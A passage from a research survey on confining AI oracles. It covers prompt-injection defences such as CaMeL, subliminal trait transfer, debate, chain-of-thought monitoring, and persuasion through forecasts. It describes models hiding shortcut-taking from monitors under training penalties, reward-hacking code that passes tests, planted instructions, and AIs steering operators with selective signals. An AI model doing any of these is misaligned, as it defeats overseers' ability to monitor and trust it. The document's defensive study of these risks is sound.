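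Deleting the answer doesn't help when people need to use it. If they ask for a program, they have to run it, and a valid program may do more than they asked for. Christiano's example is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI. Even the first valid answer in a fixed order might be harmful. He imagines a world where almost all cures for cancer also kill everyone. A fixed order would stop the AI from choosing a harmful cure, but it wouldn't make the typical cure safe.

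### Fixed fields against planted instructions

Software engineers now use checked formats to defend against a more ordinary threat, prompt injection. An AI assistant may read a web page or email containing a stranger's instructions, such as an order to forward the user's files. Language models receive their instructions and their reading material as one stream of text, so the assistant may obey the stranger.

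The defence is to separate the model that reads from the model that acts. Suppose a traveller asks which of three hotels is the cheapest that allows dogs. One model reads each hotel's page and may return only a price and a yes/no answer about dogs. If a page contains a hidden order to send the traveller's card number to a thief, the reading model may well try to follow it. But it has no access to the card number and no way to send anything, and it can't pass the order on to the acting model because neither field has room for it. At most, it can return a false price or a false "yes".

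*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects several designs that rest on this idea. The general principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In one pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a simple answer, such as whether it is an invoice. An instruction planted in one document can then corrupt the answer for that document but can't affect how the model reads the others.

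Many tasks need more than a number or a "yes". If a user asks an assistant to send some notes to Bob, and Bob's address is in a document, the reading model has to return the address as text. An attacker who has edited the document can replace the address with their own, so the notes go to the attacker even though the plan is still "send the notes to Bob's address". *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the plan but not the data it uses.

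*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system built to protect both. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each action, it checks those labels against a policy. It might, for example, block sending a private file to an address that came from an outside document.

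Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks in the benchmark. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for an assistant that handles money, but in these tasks a program can usually tell what kind of value to expect. Summarising a stranger's letter would be harder to protect, because the summary is free text.

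CaMeL's guarantees also depend on the language the model writes its plans in. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make plans hard to analyse in advance, such as jumping to another part of the program when an error occurs. An attacker who can cause an error may then influence which steps run, even if none of the attacker's text gets through. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that a program can verify properties of a plan before it runs.

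In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the developers mostly trust their models, while in the oracle problem the operators distrust the confined AI itself. Fixed fields limit what gets through in both cases. But a confined AI could give a false value in every field on its own initiative, and labels that record where a value came from wouldn't reveal it.

### When the reader is a model that learns

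So far, programs have only looked up the numbers they receive or compared them with something. If developers instead use the numbers to train another model, a format check can miss something important. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A program kept only the answers that were lists of at most ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. The researchers then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these.

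The student had seen nothing from the teacher except numbers. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The format had plenty of capacity for this, since ten numbers below 1,000 can carry about 100 bits and the whole set could carry about a million.

More worrying traits also passed through the numbers in another experiment, where the teacher had learned to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers on many other subjects. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions more often than students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

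The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. A student built on a different model usually learned the numbers without picking up the trait. The trait did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they reportedly started from the same initial weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. A model that only read the lists in its prompt did not pick up the trait, so the lists don't seem to contain a message that any capable reader could decode.

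Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and a small change in direction d gives the teacher its trait. For some unrelated input, let g describe how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by an amount proportional to g·d. Training the student to match it moves the student's weights in the direction

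(g·d) g

The part of this movement that lies along d is proportional to

d · (g·d) g = (g·d)²

A square is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move along d at all. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons besides the trait, and the argument fails. The theorem helps explain the experimental results, but it covers only one small step of training, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer.

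The effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small share of the numbers, at places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those places out of the training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. But developers can find those places only if they know which preferences to compare, and they may not know what a distrusted teacher prefers.

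Models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking output deliberately, and a program that checks only the format won't notice.

Developers who want to train a model on a confined AI's answers can reduce the risk by choosing a student with a different base model. This may be inconvenient, because companies often train new models on the output of closely related ones. Questions with a single valid answer offer stronger protection. Every teacher that factors 8,051 correctly returns 83 and 97, whether or not it has a preference for owls, so the answer can't reveal that preference to any student. The teacher could still choose which questions to leave unanswered, so developers would also need to keep that pattern out of the training data.

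## The case for natural language that people can read and question

Formal checking works when people can specify a right answer in advance, so defenders of natural language start with questions where they can't. An old example is "Have you stopped beating your wife?" A man who has never hit his wife can't safely answer "yes" or "no", because "yes" implies that he used to beat her and "no" implies that he still does. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, uses this question to argue that an oracle's accuracy has to be informative, since a technically correct answer can still mislead the listener.

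Operators could ask such a question by accident. Suppose a health ministry asks whether a second dose would make a vaccine's protection last longer, but the vaccine protects nobody. The correct answer is "no", and the ministry would probably take it to mean that one dose is enough. A probability of 0.01 would mislead it in the same way.

Supporters of short lists could reply that operators should add a fourth option to Armstrong's three, such as "the question rests on a false assumption". This would add little information to each answer, since a choice among four options carries 2 bits instead of 1.6. But the ministry would learn only that something was wrong with its question. It could test its assumptions one at a time with more yes/no questions, but it would have to think of the faulty one first, and people rarely question the assumptions that mislead them.

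An oracle that can write a sentence can point out that the vaccine doesn't work. It can also tell a scientist who is choosing between two cures that a third looks better. The scientist can ask why, and may end up asking a different question from the one they started with. Dialogue mainly protects operators from their own mistakes. It doesn't protect them from a deceptive oracle, which can leave a false assumption uncorrected in prose as easily as in a one-word "no".

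Reasons also offer some protection from the AI's mistakes, because people can check them. Suppose an oracle predicts that a dam will fail in the next big flood. If it gives only a "yes", the engineers have to either trust it or repeat the whole analysis. If it adds that the designers sized the spillway from rainfall records ending in 1960, and that three later storms exceeded anything in those records, the engineers can look this up in an afternoon. The Scientist AI's optional supporting statements would help in the same way. But true reasons can support a false conclusion. If somebody enlarged the spillway in 1985 and the oracle left that out, the engineers would still find that every statement it made was true.

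### Explanation, persuasion and debate

Opponents of free text object that an AI can use its explanations to persuade operators. Experiments have found that AI-written arguments can change people's minds, and an AI that is allowed to explain its answer can also choose which facts to mention.

The objection has some experimental support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in "consultancy" experiments, where a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. When researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates, where two models argued for opposite answers. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancy happened because the model obscured the relevant evidence.

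Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. An opponent can point out an omission more easily than a judge can discover it. In the dam example, the opposing model would only have to mention the 1985 work, and the engineers could confirm it.

Early tests of debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

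Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and gave the debaters no hidden text. Some judges picked the more plausible of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges saw a single model argue for one of the statements.

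| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | A single advocate | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people, but the single advocate didn't. Still, 58% is too low for an operator to rely on for any one decision, since a coin toss would be right half the time. People started below 50% partly because each false statement fitted a broader false belief, which about half of the judges held at the start. The samples were also small, with 507 participants across five experiments. The results for AI judges varied by model, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

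Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In more diverse groups, they gave up wrong answers more often.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Another model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued why, and a weaker model then judged the solution. They compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed, scoring judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairings of models they tried, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other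 two.

In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less on its own once it had the critic's objection, which it treated as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

They also found that a single critique without rebuttals gave nearly all the benefit. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. This result counts against the idea that questioning an AI exposes its errors. It matters less for the ministry's problem, because the question in these tasks was already the right one.

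The objection therefore holds against an explanation that nobody challenges. Operators can answer much of it by having another model criticise each explanation, and by checking the specific claims on both sides instead of judging which side sounds more convincing. However, two copies of an untrusted AI might cooperate. Carro and colleagues told their debaters which side to argue, so their results don't show what two models with a shared aim would do.

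### Reasoning written before the answer

Debate improves the text that an AI writes for its operators, but they can also inspect text that it didn't write for them. A modern reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries ideas, corrects itself and plans. Suppose a city asks an oracle which of two companies should supply its water pumps. The oracle might praise one company's prices in its explanation, but note in its chain of thought that this company's pumps would be easier to take over remotely. Both statements could be true, but the operators would learn the oracle's aim only from the chain of thought.

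The difference comes from training. Developers reward a model's explanations for seeming helpful and harmless, which can teach the model to leave out damaging facts. Standard training for reasoning rewards the final answer, and the chain of thought affects the reward only by helping the model reach that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from leading laboratories and safety groups, argues that the chain of thought can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Steps that a model writes out only because a user asked for them give a weaker guarantee, since they are part of an output that the model has been trained to make look good.

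The paper gives two reasons to expect incriminating reasoning to appear in the chain of thought. The first is that a model may be unable to do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. While the model works on one word, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a higher layer's result in a lower layer, the model must write a word and read it back. If a model had 100 layers and each could perform one step of a calculation, a calculation of 1,000 consecutive steps would have to pass through written text at least nine times.

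On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's sabotage" in the reasoning of models that went on to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable, because models could learn to stop.

Even on hard tasks, the argument about layers shows only that some of the reasoning passes through text. A model could in principle give words private meanings, or write down the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally. Private meanings are unlikely by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

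A confined AI's chain of thought is also an output channel. A chain of 5,000 words could carry very roughly 30,000 bits, and an AI that expected its operators to read it could use it to persuade them. Operators can avoid this by giving the chain to another model that returns only a flag, "suspicious" or "not suspicious", so that the AI still reasons in plain language but people receive only one bit about its reasoning. The monitor can be a weaker model that the operators trust more. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks. A confined AI might still learn to write text that fools the monitor, just as instructions planted in a web page can fool an assistant that reads it.

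OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported on 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In one type of test, researchers changed part of the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell that this had changed the model's behaviour. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The results were much worse on a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

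In one of the experiments, the researchers followed up a model's answer with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved the monitor's predictions, but they improved more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question than when it saw only the reply. Much of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that the model hadn't addressed to the questioner.

### When training reaches the reasoning

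Developers who discover cheating by reading the chain of thought might penalise models for writing about it. The March 2025 paper tested this. With light training, the penalty made models more capable and better behaved. But with enough training, models learned to hide their intentions, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. They kept cheating, and the monitor could no longer detect it.

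In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this happened by accident (Dragan and Popa 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

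Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46. Somebody who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

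This was one small run, and the model wasn't meant for release. But in a comparable run after Google had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence.

Readable reasoning is therefore good evidence only as long as nobody trains it to please its readers. The counterfactual oracle applies a similar principle to answers, since its reward doesn't depend on how people react to them. The principle is hard to follow. If people who rate a model's answers can also see its reasoning, they may reward reasoning that looks good. Korbak and colleagues warn that even training on final answers can change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Developers who repeatedly use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training may also end up favouring models whose flaws don't appear in it.

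OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and that OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training on it. The operators of a confined AI could follow the same policy by letting a monitor read the reasoning but keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the AI's reward.

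### Reasoning in vectors

Readable reasoning could also disappear because models no longer need words to reason. Inside a network, each word becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. Some researchers are building models that feed such vectors back into themselves instead of choosing a word at each step. The appeal is that a vector can carry more information into the next step. A choice among 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits.

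Korbak writes in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to reason this way. People would have seen only the agents' behaviour, not their goals, beliefs or plans. An oracle's behaviour consists of its answers. If it reasoned in vectors and answered with a number, its operators would have no words to read, and would have to test its answers or try to interpret the network's internal activity. Using numbers for the answer limits what the AI can tell people, but using them for the reasoning has the opposite effect of limiting what people can find out about the AI.

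*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. This might help, but whoever graded the translations would have to know what the vectors meant. Otherwise, developers might reward translations that merely sounded plausible, and the result would again be text written to satisfy a reader.

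Leading models have already become harder to read. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it considers better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Operators can learn less from what a model writes when it can work out more without writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the models did competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. The length of problem that each model could solve half the time was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

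When Astra writes out its reasoning, people can still mostly follow it, though the institute found that the text was more compressed than before and contained more unclear phrases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for several reasons. Models are getting better at solving problems without words and at controlling their own reasoning. They also now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This mixing weakens the distinction between text written for a reader and reasoning that people only inspect. An oracle that thinks, answers a question and then thinks again could carry habits from its supervised answers into its reasoning.

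Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, called Astra's ability to do hard mathematics without writing out its steps "extremely concerning". Pachocki replied that confused reporting could set off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Both men had signed the 2025 position paper. Part of the argument is about recurrent depth, which lets a model do more processing before it writes the next word. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI used only a little of it and thinks it did minimal harm. The post argues that general gains in ability can't explain the whole decline.

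Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already deteriorated. This is consistent with the lesson of Google's accident, because Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, while this training aims at reasoning that helps a monitor predict what the model will do. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

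Operators can also choose a model that is easier to read. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing time and sacrifices a little capability, but these drawbacks are minor for a confined oracle that answers a few important questions.

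## How one number can steer a decision

How much readability operators should give up for safety depends on whether an AI needs words to manipulate them. Kamenica (2019), an economist, lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. An AI that can write could try all three, for example by threatening an operator or explaining how to get around a safeguard. A single number leaves little room for threats or instructions, but it is still information that people act on.

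### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without further evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must report the result truthfully.

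A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a flawed one, whose result is "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it names the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The probability that a person it names is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough for the judge to convict. Convictions double from 30% to 60%, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

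A long and eloquent report couldn't achieve more under these rules. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, so the judge will convict at most 60% of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a signal that only recommends an action can do as much for the sender as any other signal. So one bit is enough to steer a choice between two actions, and four bits are enough for sixteen.

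The judge gets the verdict right for 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if everybody were acquitted. This isn't quite manipulation, because the judge has no reason to reject the report even after seeing how it works. People who don't know the rule are in more danger. If the judge believed that the investigation never made mistakes, the prosecutor could choose one that named all 100 defendants, and the judge would convict them all.

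Operators can limit this kind of persuasion by demanding more certainty. Suppose an AI wants them to run as many of its programs as possible, and 30% of the programs are safe. If they run anything that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the AI can get them to run up to 60% of the programs. If they insist on 90%, it can get them to run only a third. But a strict standard makes it easier to talk people out of acting. Suppose 95% of a laboratory's experiments are safe, and the laboratory cancels any that is less than 90% likely to be safe. An AI that wanted to slow the work could warn about the 5 unsafe experiments in every 100 and 44 of the safe ones. Just under 90% of the experiments it warned about would be safe, so the laboratory would cancel all of them, nearly half its work.

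### When the sender can change the result

These results depend on the prosecutor committing to a rule. A prosecutor who could change the result after seeing it would always report "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing from the report and would convict nobody.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a model in which the official rule binds the sender only some of the time. Otherwise the sender reports whatever they like, and the reader can't tell which reports followed the rule. In the courtroom, the prosecutor would have to make up for the false reports by making the official investigation more accurate. If the rule binds 80% of the time, the investigation can wrongly implicate only two in seven innocent defendants, and convictions stay at 60%. If it binds 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, the investigation has to be perfect. Below that, the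 judge won't convict even if the investigation is perfect, so convictions drop to zero.

Distrust can even leave the reader better off. In an example from the same paper, a government wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. When the chance that the government does not alter the report falls from 100% to two thirds, the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the firm now needs a more informative report to be persuaded to invest heavily.

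A trained AI may be better able than a prosecutor to commit to a rule. Once developers stop changing its weights, it applies the same rule to every case, and operators can learn that rule by testing the AI on cases with known answers. If they found that it wrongly said "guilty" for three in seven innocent people, they would probably look for another oracle, an option the judge in the model doesn't have. However, an AI that recognises tests could follow one rule during them and another afterwards. The operators would then be like a judge who doesn't know when the official rule applies.

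An AI that can't make binding commitments can also hurt the people it is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives an example in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak, and can prove it publicly. Without the AI, the attacker can't tell and launches a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that wants to help will reveal the defender's strength whenever the defender is strong, and the attacker then stays away, which raises the defender's payoff to 3. But silence then reveals that the defender is weak, so the attacker launches a major attack and the defender's payoff is −10. If the two cases are equally likely, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing to say nothing in either case, but without a binding commitment it would speak up whenever the defender was strong.

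Another sender with opposite aims can undo the prosecutor's gain. Suppose a defence lawyer orders a test that proves the guilt of one of the 60 people named. Only 29 of the other 59 (49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor would have done better with a perfect investigation.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies a similar idea to a person with several AI advisers, each with different aims. Its main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to what the person wants. For example, an adviser that cares only about cost and another that cares only about safety can together meet this condition for a person who cares about both. The condition fails if every adviser mainly wants to escape. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) covers the harder case of a single misaligned adviser and derives bounds on how well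 a person will do over a series of yes/no decisions.

### A forecast that makes itself true

A forecast can change the event it is about, whereas the prosecutor's report can't change whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail this year. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore each be correct if published.

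Suppose the AI's reward depends on its squared error, with 1 standing for failure and 0 for survival. When a forecast p is correct, its expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. It is about nine times smaller if the AI causes the panic, because a bank that almost certainly fails is easier to predict than one that probably survives. This gives the AI a reason to cause the panic even if it wishes nobody harm. It would prefer even a forecast of 80% after a panic to the forecast of 10% without one, because the 80% forecast is 19 points too low but has an expected error of only 0.046.

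Auditors wouldn't find the problem by checking the AI's record. If the AI made the same forecast for 100 such banks, about 99 would fail, as it had said. To find the problem, the auditors would have to work out that only about 10 would have failed if the AI had forecast 10%.

The counterfactual oracle avoids this by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's own effects, but they say nobody knows how to train one. Telling the oracle to choose whichever correct forecast is better for humanity would require it to share human values, and the point of building an oracle was to avoid relying on that.

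### Why rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study forecasts that do. They use the example of a bank whose risk of a run changes gradually with the forecast, and for which a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. They prove that an AI choosing among correct forecasts will never choose one that lies between two others, so it won't pick 60%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

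The AI can do better still by giving a false forecast. According to the paper's formula, announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6%, so the expected squared error is only 0.054. An AI rewarded for keeping this error low would therefore predict that a run is certain, a forecast that is harmful and slightly too high.

A short calculation shows how large such distortions can be. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after the AI has forecast p. The expected squared error is

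p² − 2p f(p) + f(p)

Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2)

Here f′(p) is how much the true probability rises per unit rise in the forecast. If the forecast has no influence, f′(p) is zero and the AI does best by forecasting honestly. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the AI exaggerates by giving a forecast further from 50% than the true probability. Suppose a forecast of 80% would be correct, and each extra ten points in the forecast raise the true probability by one point. The AI does best by forecasting about 84%, which makes the true probability 80.4%. With this little influence, the forecast can never be more than five points off.

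This bound is reassuring if people react mildly and gradually to the prediction. It doesn't cover the bank whose depositors all panic when the prediction reaches 50%, because the true probability jumps at that point.

For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that operators who know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes can choose a scoring rule that makes the errors as small as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, if raising the forecast by one percentage point can raise the true probability by a point, errors can be kept to about one point. Their rule then makes accuracy near 67% over 100,000 times as important as accuracy near 50%, so an AI trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every scoring rule with errors this small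 has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. Even a rule that keeps forecasts almost correct can leave the AI with a preference between calm and panic.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes/no forecasts. Chan constructs simple rules that avoid this in a model where users can audit the forecaster.

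Developers could also change how the AI arrives at its forecast. They could start with some forecast, work out what would happen if people read it, use the result as the next forecast, and repeat. For the bank whose depositors panic at 50%, starting at 30% leads to 10%, where the forecast stays. The AI never compares calm with panic, so it has no reason to prefer either. But starting at 60% leads to 99%, so the bank's survival depends on which starting forecast the developers happened to choose.

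### Questions that limit the forecaster's influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest choosing questions where the oracle's influence doesn't matter. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the oracle's best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

Suppose an oracle has to name the company whose shares will rise most next week, and being named adds two percentage points to a company's rise. If the leading company would gain 8% without being named and the runner-up 5%, naming the runner-up would lift it only to 7%. The question is then top answer preserving, and the oracle does best by naming the leader. If the runner-up would instead gain 7%, naming it would lift it to 9%, above the leader's 8%, so the oracle could make either company win by naming it.

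The question about the bank fails this test. If depositors stay calm when they hear nothing from the oracle, the best answer is "it will survive", which has a 90% chance of being right. But if people hear the answer, "it will fail" has a 99% chance of being right.

To use the test, operators have to know, before they ask the oracle, roughly how far ahead the best answer is and how strongly people will react. This is easy for a question about tomorrow's rain, but operators who already knew how far ahead the leading company was in a question about share prices would have little need for the oracle. The test also doesn't cover an oracle that has a goal other than its reward and reports selectively, as the prosecutor does.

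*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking for a separate forecast for each way people might react. "The bank has a 10% chance of failing if depositors stay and a 99% chance if they run" is correct whatever the depositors do after reading it. Conditional forecasts also help when no single forecast could be correct. If a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads people to relax, so that cases rise, both forecasts turn out wrong. A forecast of few cases with distancing and many without it can still be correct.

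But the AI may have a reason to lie about the options people don't choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Suppose these are treatments A and B, and doctors give whichever one the AI says is more likely to work. If the AI is honest, they choose A, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, they choose B, which works half as often as A. But B's results are easier to predict, so the AI's expected error falls to about 0.19. Its forecast for B is accurate, and nobody discovers the lie about A because nobody receives A.

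Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such problems for every way people might choose. One of their remedies is to reward the AI for the result, such as the number of patients cured, instead of for accuracy. This works if the operators can write down everything they care about, including side effects.

The other remedy is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability after people have read it, ignoring how predictable the event was. In the bank example, this gap is zero for both 10% and 99%, so the AI no longer prefers the panic, although it has no reason to avoid it either. To estimate the squared gap from n similar cases, operators can use

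(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

where p is the forecast and s is the share of cases in which the event happened. With only one bank, n − 1 is zero and the formula doesn't work. Operators would need several comparable banks whose depositors had all reacted to the same forecast.

### Two forecasters in competition

Under Hudson's scheme, where two forecasters compete for the better score, the lie about treatment A wouldn't benefit either one. Suppose both claim that A works only 20% of the time, so that the doctors will choose B. Either can then win by telling the truth. If the doctors go by the more favourable forecast for each treatment, an honest forecast of 50% makes them choose A. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster's reward is the difference, 0.09.

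Hudson also proves that any scoring scheme that achieves this without favouring particular outcomes must be zero-sum, so one forecaster's gain is always the other's loss. Operators therefore shouldn't expect ordinary training to create the right incentives by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed enough to cover everything the forecasts might influence. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, which leaves the forecasters free to influence which dish the professor orders. Searching a long list is manageable, since repeatedly halving a list of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons.

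Competition over a single published forecast can make things worse. Suppose two AIs forecast the bank's failure, and the newspaper publishes the average. If both say 10%, depositors stay calm and neither AI wins. If one switches to 99%, the average rises to 54.5%, the depositors panic and the bank almost certainly fails, so that AI wins by a wide margin. Competition helps only when the forecasts are conditional on the reaction through which they affect the outcome. Conditioning on the reaction is easier for doctors who choose the treatment themselves than for a newspaper with a million readers.

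### Fewer bits and the size of the stakes

A narrow channel limits how many outcomes an AI can choose among, since two possible answers can lead to at most two different decisions. This is a real restriction when operators have many options, but when they have few, a wider channel may add nothing. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) derives a limit on what each additional message is worth to a sender. It also finds that when the sender only wants to move people away from their default choice, messages beyond a certain number (two for the prosecutor) have no value.

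Suppose each possible answer would lead to a different and unrelated outcome, and one outcome in a million would be a catastrophe. With a one-bit answer, the chance that an AI could cause a catastrophe by choosing its answer is about two in a million. With 20 bits, it is about 65%. This is the best case for narrow output, and it applies to disasters that nobody had in mind when they asked the question.

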